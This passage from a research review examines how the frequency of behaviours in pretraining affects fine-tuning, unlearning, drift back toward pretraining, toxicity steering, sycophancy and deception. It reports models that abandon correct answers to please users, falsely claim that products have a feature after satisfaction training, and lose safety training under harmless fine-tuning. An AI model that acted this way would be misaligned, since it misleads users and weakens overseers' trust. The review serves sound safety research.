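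Now suppose that every character discourages friendships 0.009% of the time. The starting probability is the same, but it stays at 0.009% however much fine-tuning favors Ducky. A behavior's overall frequency therefore can't predict whether fine-tuning on something else will bring it out. That depends on how often the behavior accompanies the trained one in the same character. This might also help explain why alignment text in pretraining didn't reliably protect against emergent misalignment, since stories about an AI that obeys its overseers don't necessarily weaken a link between reckless financial advice and malice.

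Even counting documents that mention both behaviors can miss a link between them. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents that connected discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. These documents never mentioned rubber ducks, and a check of the whole training set found no document that described both the duck style and the whisky recommendation. After fine-tuning on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time. The equivalent figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

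The links did not always work in both directions. Training on the second trait brought out the first in 97% to 100% of answers for two of the characters, but training a model to discourage friendships never brought out the duck style. The researchers suggest this is because the training answers discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, so each answer was evidence for a character who doesn't talk like a duck.

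Developers may be able to find some of these links without fine-tuning. When models trained on the documents were instructed to show the first trait, they showed the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average, depending on the character. The same instructions had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents. Developers would still have to guess which traits to try and which unwanted behaviors to look for.

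These experiments don't show that ordinary pretraining creates links this strong. The models were trained on the documents after pretraining, when they were already assistants, and the documents made up about half of the text in that extra stage. Many of the documents also stated the connection far more explicitly than ordinary writing does. For example, the instructions for one set specified that a preference for owls and acacia trees was a marker of the character, and that anyone who didn't prefer owls had no favorite tree. On the web, people who like owls have all sorts of favorite trees, so their writing would give a model much less basis for connecting the two.

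## Are common behaviors harder to remove?

Facts that were common in the pretraining data seem to be harder to remove than rare ones. For propensities, the evidence is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. The findings disagree partly because "remove" can refer to several different outcomes.

### Suppressed or erased

Suppressing a behavior stops the model from showing it on ordinary prompts. Erasing it also destroys the internal representations that produced it, so that no prompt can bring it back. A developer may also want the behavior to stay absent after more fine-tuning, perhaps by a customer who isn't thinking about safety. Even an erased behavior can be retaught, but that should take longer than reviving a suppressed one.

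The SFT calculation gives a baseline for suppression. If a developer fine-tunes a flattering model only on candid replies, each example lowers the log-odds of flattery by $p$, the current probability of flattery. Reducing that probability to 1% takes 92.4 units of training from a starting rate of 10%, 102.6 from 50%, and 105.7 from 90%. A behavior that starts out nine times as common takes only about 14% more training to suppress, because most of the training again comes at the end, when $p$ is small. By this calculation, prevalence should hardly affect suppression. The calculation doesn't cover whether the behavior is erased or later returns.

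Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that suppression and erasure can happen at very different speeds. They pretrained small networks on an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol had several interchangeable expressions, like synonyms. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expressions, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The other three soon fell from half of the network's output to almost none. But when one of them appeared in the input, the network still treated it as equivalent to the three in the fine-tuning data and used it to predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

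The researchers' explanation is that different forces drive the two changes. While the network still writes the unwanted expressions, every update pushes against them in the same direction, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ the parameters have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Later updates are mostly random noise, which partly cancels out, and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed is then

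$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions.

A network pretrained on English and French text behaved similarly. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped producing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The network recovered immediately if the researchers reintroduced French before this deterioration, but relearned French much less well if they waited. In tests of formatting habits in larger code-writing models, the behavior disappeared before its representations deteriorated in only some cases.

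These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may often suppress a behavior without running long enough to erase it. Fine-tuning until noise erases the behavior is unattractive because the noise presumably also damages other abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't use. Luo and colleagues found that penalizing movement away from the pretrained parameters could preserve the unwanted representations, so a developer who uses such a penalty to protect general ability may also protect the unwanted behavior. The study did not test whether common behaviors take longer to erase, since the interchangeable expressions were all equally common in pretraining.

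### Frequent facts resist unlearning

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, varied frequency by inventing 10,000 people and writing biographies for them. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The researchers trained models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. After training, the models could answer about 80% of questions about the other half in both the frequent and infrequent groups, so the two groups were at about the same level before unlearning.

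The researchers then tried to remove particular facts, such as each person's employer, using only questions and answers. They minimized a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first part falls as the model loses the targeted answers, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting material the developer wants to keep. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the simplest version, the first part reverses the usual training objective, so training makes the right answer less probable.

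In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups, along similar curves. The researchers also had the model complete sentences from the biographies, which they had not used in the unlearning. The model kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the repeated biographies than on the others. Frequency had little effect on suppression, much as the calculation predicts, but a clear effect on how much of the knowledge survived. The pattern held at every model size and with a second method based on preference training. Larger models also lost the answers to questions but kept even more of the biographies.

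Models trained to answer "I don't know", by contrast, could still complete more than 98% of the biographies in both groups. Frequency had no visible effect because this method erased almost nothing.

The researchers then tested real facts in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, including the capitals of countries and who wrote particular books. They counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. The median fact in the frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as the median fact in the infrequent group. For the same loss of general ability, the model kept more of the frequent facts. When it did stop giving the frequent answers, it could still recognize them in a true-or-false test, where its score stayed within 1% of the original.

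Frequency is hard to separate from the other things that make a real fact prominent. A model has learned far more about France than about Tuvalu, and making it forget France's capital may require disturbing more of that related knowledge. The invented biographies avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the details at random, so they are better evidence that frequency itself matters. However, the models were tiny and frequency differed only tenfold.

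Knowledge from pretraining also seems harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. In models that handle both images and text, *PULSE* (2025) found that removing facts learned in pretraining reduced the model's general ability by over 90%, compared with at most about 10% for facts learned in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones taught to the model by fine-tuning. Under the same settings, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within one pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

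They also proved that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always removes some other knowledge too. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without this loss by restoring the parameters from before the fine-tuning. But neither study isolates the effect of frequency, since the pretrained facts were older and more entangled with other knowledge as well as more common. The size of the damage may also depend on the training settings. When Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, a fivefold increase in the learning rate reversed which one looked better.

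There is also an argument that rare things are harder to unlearn. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a measure of how strongly a model has memorized a training example:

$$\text{mem} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with the example}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it})$$

The score is highest for unusual examples that a model gets right only because it saw them, and the paper argues that these take more steps to unlearn. This doesn't really conflict with the results on biographies, because unlearning here means making the model behave as if one example had never been in the data. If thousands of other documents say that Paris is the capital of France, the model behaves the same without one of them, so there is nothing to unlearn. Removing the fact itself means undoing the effect of all those documents.

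Researchers can also predict difficulty without counting documents. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores each item by the internal pathways the model uses for it. Unlearning was 2.4 to 3.7 points more effective on items this score rated easy than on a standard selection. The gain is modest, but such a score could help developers who can't search a model's pretraining data.

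### Drift back toward pretraining

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, as it did in *Safety Pretraining*. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. The more probability the model assigns to a text, the fewer bits the text takes to encode, so better prediction means smaller files. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so if it has to fit a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves the most bits by fitting the huge one well.

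Now suppose that a little new data disturbs a model trained on a large pretraining set $D_1$ and a small alignment set $D_2$. Under their assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to } D_2}{\text{loss of fit to } D_1} \sim \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. By this rule, disturbing the largest K2-Horizon model should damage what it learned in SFT roughly 50 times as much as what it learned earlier, because the earlier data was about 50 times larger than the SFT data.

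One weakness of the theorem as an account of fine-tuning is that it describes a model that fits all the datasets together, whereas developers normally fine-tune without returning to the pretraining data. That data could then influence fine-tuning only through the parameters pretraining produced, and the theorem doesn't describe how. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main theoretical limitation.

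Even if the theorem is right, it concerns the size of whole datasets, not how common a behavior is within them. An elastic model would drift back to whatever the base model did. That would make sycophancy harder to remove, since base models often side with the user, but it would help remove a habit that the base model rarely showed.

In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training loss was lower for the later checkpoints trained on earlier responses in all 27 comparisons, although sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This is consistent with a pull toward the starting point, but the earlier checkpoints' responses may also have been easier to predict.

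In the other test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe responses started out safer but lost safety faster, and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models pretrained on more data (2, 2.5 or 3 trillion tokens). Because the later fine-tuning data was unsafe, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from models reverting to pretrained behavior and how much from the new examples.

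Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a similar rebound from a formula in which the size of the pretraining data doesn't appear. Let $a$ be the share of a model's responses that are aligned, and let $\pi_i^{+}$ and $\pi_i^{-}$ be the probabilities of next token $i$ in aligned and misaligned responses. In the simplest version, the rebound is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a\sum_i \left(\pi_i^{+}\right)^2 + (1-a)\sum_i \left(\pi_i^{-}\right)^2$$

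A negative value means that the model tends to become less aligned, although the effect of the fine-tuning data can outweigh the rebound. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the responses are. It is 1 if they all begin with the same token and 0.05 if they are split evenly among 20 first tokens.

Suppose 95% of a model's responses are aligned and the misaligned ones are spread over 20 opening tokens. If every aligned response begins with "Sorry", the rebound is about −0.95. If the aligned responses are also spread over 20 openings, it is −0.045, about a twentieth as strong. Narrow safety training should therefore be more fragile, and experiments that varied the diversity of the safety data were consistent with this. The formula also applies in reverse, so a strongly misaligned model should tend to rebound toward alignment. A developer could therefore see rebound in a behavior that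 was never common in pretraining.

Huang and colleagues also found that after a model lost its alignment, it relearned it faster than it had the first time. This happened with safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. If the model had simply returned to its pretrained state, the second round of training should have been as slow as the first. Fine-tuning apparently leaves a trace that ordinary tests don't detect, and an unwanted behavior that a developer has trained away might leave one too.

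The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects the drift. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected sets of 3,000 examples from the same 15,000 harmless ones, according to how strongly each example would change the model. Before this fine-tuning, attacks on the safety training of one 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 2.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 5.8% of the time with examples of medium strength, 12.7% with a random selection, and 18.4% with the strongest examples. The strongest examples also left the model's outputs closest to those of the pretrained model.

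The pretraining data was the same in each case, so its size can't explain the differences. The strongest examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual wordy style. Learning a terse format may undo some of what post-training changed, even when the content is harmless. The researchers found only modest evidence that these examples push the parameters directly back toward their pretrained values. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41 in parts of the last layer, with no detectable effect in the middle layers.

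### A more toxic model that was easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, that a behavior can be easier to remove when it is more common in the pretraining data. They suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text might not represent toxicity separately from other things, in which case suppressing it would also damage harmless abilities.

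They started with a toy network that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions. With so little room, the directions for different features must overlap. For each feature, the researchers measured the overlap with its closest neighbor:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j \right|$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$, so $E_i$ is 0 if $\mathbf{v}_i$ is perpendicular to all the other features' vectors and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap toward the average.

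The researchers then pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture. As the share rose to 20%, the base models wrote more toxic text. They also became better at identifying toxic statements. Simple classifiers that detected toxicity from the models' internal activations were slightly more accurate on average for the 25% model than for the model without 4chan posts, and more of the 25% model's attention heads represented toxicity especially well.

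The researchers mainly tested control by steering the model. While it wrote, they shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, without changing any parameters. The table shows average toxicity on one of the two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
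| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without intervention, the model with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the model with none, but it was less toxic with every method. Weak steering of this model produced less toxicity than strong steering of the model without 4chan data, and it did less harm to the prediction of ordinary text. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model without 4chan data.

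The results were more mixed for methods that change the parameters. After SFT on general instruction data, the model with 4chan data was only slightly less toxic than the one without it. The gap was much larger after preference training. Both methods produced their lowest toxicity scores at 15% 4chan data, but the scores at 10% were almost as low. SFT still lowered the score of the initially more toxic model by 11.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the other.

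This is good evidence that a common propensity can be easier to suppress, but not that steering erases it. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who can run the model without it gets the more toxic base model back. The researchers didn't test whether toxicity returned after further fine-tuning. They did test attacks that search for a string of text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these attacks worked about equally well on both models (80% and 82%). With strong steering, they worked 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with it.

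4chan may also be an unusually favorable case because its posts have a distinctive style, which could make their toxicity easy to separate from other text. Flattery appears in thank-you notes, reviews and friendly conversation, so adding more of it might not produce as distinct a direction.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments on facts and toxicity had different aims. To remove a fact, a developer must stop the model from giving a particular answer, however someone asks for it. The model has probably learned to produce a frequent fact in many contexts, so training it not to answer a direct question can still leave it able to state the fact in a biography. Removing a propensity only requires the model to prefer another response that it can already give. The model pretrained on misalignment text ended up better behaved after post-training, which also suggests that exposure to a bad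 propensity doesn't necessarily make it hard to remove.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the method of removal matters even among facts. Merullo and colleagues found that editing a model's internal representations with a simple formula worked more reliably on relations whose names often appeared together. Krishnan and colleagues found that unlearning through fine-tuning worked less well on frequent facts in a model from the same OLMo family. A frequent fact may have both a clean representation, which helps direct editing, and many routes to the answer, which hinder unlearning from a limited set of questions.

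Preference training helped much more than SFT in the toxicity experiment. This may be because preference training includes examples of worse responses. A model that can tell toxic from polite text can learn from the contrast between better and worse responses, but it may make little use of that ability when it only imitates good ones. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their models could also help settle whether a behavior is more likely to return if the model saw it more often in pretraining. Researchers could take models pretrained with and without 4chan data, train both to the same low rate of toxicity, and then count how many toxic examples it takes to raise each model's rate to 50%. If the numbers are similar, the cleaner representation of toxicity helps suppress it without making it easier to revive. If the model pretrained with 4chan data needs far fewer examples, its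 low toxicity would be a poor guide to how safe it will be after a customer fine-tunes it.

### The order of pretraining data

How easily fine-tuning removes one behavior without affecting another can vary, even when both are equally common at the end of pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In one group of networks, both tasks were equally common throughout training. In the other, training began with 90% copy-last and moved steadily to an even split.

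The researchers then fine-tuned each network to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Networks with the balanced schedule also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep, while those with the uneven schedule mostly didn't. This was true whichever task the researchers suppressed, and the copy-first schedule gave equivalent results.

Disabling parts of the networks suggested why. Without the attention block in the second layer, the balanced networks lost much of their accuracy on both tasks, while the uneven ones almost completely failed at copy-first but still got copy-last right 99% of the time. Learning one task before the other had apparently led to separate pathways, so fine-tuning could change one without affecting the other. The comparison is limited, however, because only 22 of the 100 balanced networks learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of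 the uneven ones.

The total amount of each task also differed between these schedules, but a second experiment controlled for that. The researchers invented short profiles with rules such as "Bob is always a builder". In one schedule, about 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total exposure to rule-breaking profiles was the same. After fine-tuning on profiles that followed the rules, both groups of networks almost never broke them in free writing. But when prompts directly tested a rule, the networks trained on the constant share gave a higher probability to breaking it.

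The number of rule-breaking profiles would have predicted no difference, and the starting rate would have predicted a difference in the wrong direction, because the networks with the rising schedule broke the rules more often in free writing just before fine-tuning. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied when to introduce safety material, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. The material was of the same kinds as in *Safety Pretraining*: rewritten harmful pages, dialogues with refusals, and warning markers. Some models trained on it from the start. Others trained on filtered, safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before the material was introduced. A fourth group trained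 only on the filtered text.

With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, harmful compliance returned least in those that had started at about 20%. But starting from the beginning worked best with a procedure that discards possible continuations likely to lead to a warning marker.

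Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal activations, especially when the data included warning markers. But the models whose activations separated the two most cleanly were not always the safest under ordinary sampling. A clean internal representation of harm may therefore help most with methods that use it directly, as steering does with toxicity, and may do less to keep an unwanted behavior from returning on its own.

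Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, which confounds the timing results. The total amount can't fully explain the pattern, since the models that saw the most were not consistently the safest. To isolate timing, researchers would need to give every model the same number of safety documents and vary only the point in training when they appear.

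## Deception, sycophancy, roleplay and harmful compliance compared

Many of the experiments so far used behaviors that researchers could control easily, such as recalling facts about invented people. Sycophancy, deception, roleplay and compliance with harmful requests are harder to study, partly because nobody seems to have measured how common any of them is in web text. They also depend on pretraining in different ways. Base models readily agree with people and write in character, but sustained deception requires the ability to deceive as well as the tendency. Developers add most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests after pretraining.

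### Sycophancy in base models

Pretraining text evidently contains enough sycophantic passages for a model to learn what sycophancy is, although nobody has counted them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that a direction for sycophancy formed in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or at most about 13 billion tokens. Directions from pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, though they kept changing during pretraining. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be what limits sycophancy.

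Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models are sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues review the early results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base models from Google, but the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or none.

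Yao and colleagues resolve much of this disagreement by separating deference to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer during a conversation. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints of open models. For deference, they put a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. They measured how firmly a model held its own answer by its lead over the suggested one:

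$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The suggestion reduces the lead by an amount called the push, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, which is a lead of 1.1 (the natural log of 60/20). A push of 2 changes its answer. If post-training moves the probabilities to 98% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer, although the suggestion still reduces the lead by the same amount.

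In the real models, post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. A researcher who counts only changed answers could therefore mistake greater confidence for reduced deference. Every base model showed deference as measured by the push, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The base model and its released version ranked pairs of suggestions in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons.

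The tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects came mostly from post-training. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models gave up at most about 20% of their correct answers, even among those they held least firmly. Released post-trained models gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers.

That seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that base models often gave up correct answers, but both studies tested the base model Llama 3.1. It rarely gave in to a bare objection, but switched about half the time when the user named a wrong alternative. Yang and colleagues used up to four rebuttals, the strongest of which included justifications and citations, and it switched 59% of the time. The questions also differed, but the starting probability of this kind of sycophancy clearly depends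 on what the user says.

### When sycophancy appears

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints. They described an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, and wrote the assistant's first verdict on it themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then compared how often the model changed that verdict after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark.

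In Olmo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. In a small K2-Horizon model, it was already large at the earliest checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. The jump in Olmo 3 suggests that a small amount of assistant-formatted text can matter more than a much larger amount of ordinary flattery, although midtraining also changed other parts of the data.

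Across 29 models, the average rate of giving in changed by a median of 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the finished assistant. So a base model's average rate can be a reasonable first guess at its assistant's, but it poorly predicts which questions the assistant will give in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly disagreement affected each answer in six finished models, after allowing for how the model behaved without pressure. Using the effect measured in the base model reduced the remaining error by at most 15%, while using the effect measured in the same model just after preference training reduced it by 85% to 98%.

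The best prediction from another assistant built on the same base model removed only 44% of the error. Two such assistants can be equally sycophantic on average and still give in on different questions. Predictions from the base model were more informative when developers applied RL to it directly, without SFT. They removed 33% to 94% of the error on a broader measure.

Research on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that post-training strengthens mechanisms already present in the base model. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the ones that carry a user's stated opinion. Seven of the ten most important were the same in the base model and the finished assistant. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest but hardly changed the heads that retrieve the answer.

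### Preference training and warmth

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people often prefer responses that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three open models with public training recipes, and the table gives the range across those models. "Flattering advice" includes validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful assumptions. The SFT column also includes the effects of any separate midtraining stage.

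| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after rebuttals | 59% to 78% | 51% to 61% | 45% to 64% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71% to 72% | 80% to 92% | 82% to 92% |
| Gives flattering advice | 41% to 53% | 75% to 84% | 74% to 88% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. SFT generally brought the largest increase in flattering advice. All three models abandoned correct answers less often after SFT than they had as base models, but SmolLM3's rate had already fallen to 24.5% by the end of midtraining, and SFT raised it to 53.4%. RL with automatically checked answers, which followed preference training, raised Olmo 3's agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, one of the largest late increases.

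The training data supports the same conclusion. For each model, the four datasets that scored highest on the sycophancy direction were all SFT datasets, and SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. However, much of that SFT data was written by stronger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have contributed indirectly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why preference training can have such mixed effects. With a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the ideal change in a model's rate of agreement on a given prompt is

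$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the starting probability of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{R/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $m_1$ is three times $m_0$, agreement rises from 1% to only 2.9%, but from 50% to 75%. Preference training therefore changes agreement most on questions where the starting model has a substantial chance of giving either response. The reward determines whether agreement rises or falls.

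The researchers tested whether public reward models favor sycophancy by generating, for each of many factual questions, 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The overall effect of preference training can therefore depend on which group of questions the prompts resemble.

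Sycophancy can also increase when developers train a model for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. On questions with objective answers, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user both stated a wrong belief and expressed emotion.

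The researchers repeated the experiment on three of the models, this time fine-tuning them on responses rewritten to be cold and concise. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

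Ibrahim and colleagues expected this result because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, so warm language and accommodation should appear together in human writing. This would be a naturally occurring version of the links that Hahm and colleagues created between unrelated traits. If this explanation is right, the frequency of flattery matters less than how often warm speakers in the pretraining data tell people they are wrong. Researchers could test this by adding text about kind but blunt people to the pretraining data, then repeating the warmth training.

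Developers can reduce sycophancy as well. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which penalizing agreement in the reward made the selected responses less sycophantic. But it is unclear how much further fine-tuning it would take to bring the sycophancy back.

### Deception

The deception that worries developers is a model leading a user to believe something that the model has the information to recognize as false. A base model that writes a con artist's next line is predicting fiction, and a novel can contain hundreds of lies without misleading its reader.

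*The Secret Agenda* (2025) comes closest to giving a figure for how common deception is in pretraining data. It reports that emails from Enron, which collapsed after a huge accounting fraud, make up about 0.16% of the Pile, a public training corpus, and suggests that models may have learned deceptive strategies from them. But most of these emails are presumably about ordinary business, and the figure leaves out every other source of deception, so the share of the corpus that is deceptive could be higher or lower than 0.16%.

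*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a forum essay, argues that a model that becomes deceptive during fine-tuning will probably reuse abilities it learned from human text in pretraining. Deceiving someone for long requires inventing plausible lies, predicting what the other person will believe, and keeping the false story separate from the truth. A pretrained model can already do this when it writes dishonest characters. If RL rewards deception, adapting those abilities should be much easier than developing new ones.

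The essay gives the example of a scorer that slightly favors flattery. If the model associates flattery with deceit and candor with honesty, rewarding flattery might also strengthen a character who only pretends to be honest. The argument is plausible but is not experimental evidence. It also depends on whether deception appears in the pretraining data, not on how often. Once a model has learned to sustain a lie, training on another million examples might make little difference.

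As a test, the essay proposes finding the parts of a base model that are active when it writes deceitful characters, then monitoring them during fine-tuning. Rising activity on ordinary requests would suggest that training was reusing those parts. If the model became skilled at deception while they stayed inactive, the essay's argument would look wrong.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model to lie more often may only teach it to tell simple lies, which could be little more than a reflex. A high rate of false answers after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at long-term deception or more willing to attempt it.

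Training for user satisfaction can make simple false claims much more common. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model act as a shopping assistant for users who wanted a product with a particular feature. The model's information sometimes showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature and sometimes didn't mention the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B said the cheapest product had the feature.

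| Information given to the model | Before training | After training | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 3.0 |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 2.8 |

The two shifts in log-odds are close, as the formula for RL with a drift penalty predicts if the reward for a false claim is about the same in both cases. The claim with the higher starting rate also ended up more common. This is consistent with starting probability playing a role, but two conditions on one model are not much evidence. Liang and colleagues seem to use "base" for the model before this training, so the starting rates may not be those of a raw pretrained model.

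When the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature, its answers suggested that training had mostly changed its claims rather than its ability to identify the true answer. The result is therefore closer to deception than to confusion.

Other rewards have had less effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models in dealings with customers and counted a false statement as deceptive only after checking that the model knew what the customer was entitled to. Training with rewards that favored the business did not raise the rate of deception beyond noise, while training for honesty lowered it significantly. Grading the model on how well it deceived made some of its remaining lies more successful but did not make it lie more often.

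Deception can also increase as a side effect of training on bad advice. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 for honesty after training on good medical advice and 38.0 after training on bad medical advice. They then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. At 1% bad advice, the honesty score fell by 25% from its original level for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

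The share of bad advice in the training data poorly predicted deception on a second test, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its written reasoning. Llama's deception rate was 26% after training on ordinary data alone, 21% when bad advice made up 5% of the data, 31% when it made up 30%, and 27% when it made up 50%. The test has only about 180 scenarios, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

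Reducing simple dishonesty may not require specialized data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on several datasets of honest answers, many of them given in response to instructions to be dishonest. A standard set of instructions and responses, included only for comparison, also led to high honesty scores. The researchers suggest that ordinary chat training may encourage honesty by itself. These results don't show whether such training would remove a sustained strategy of deception, or how long the improvement would last.

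### Roleplay

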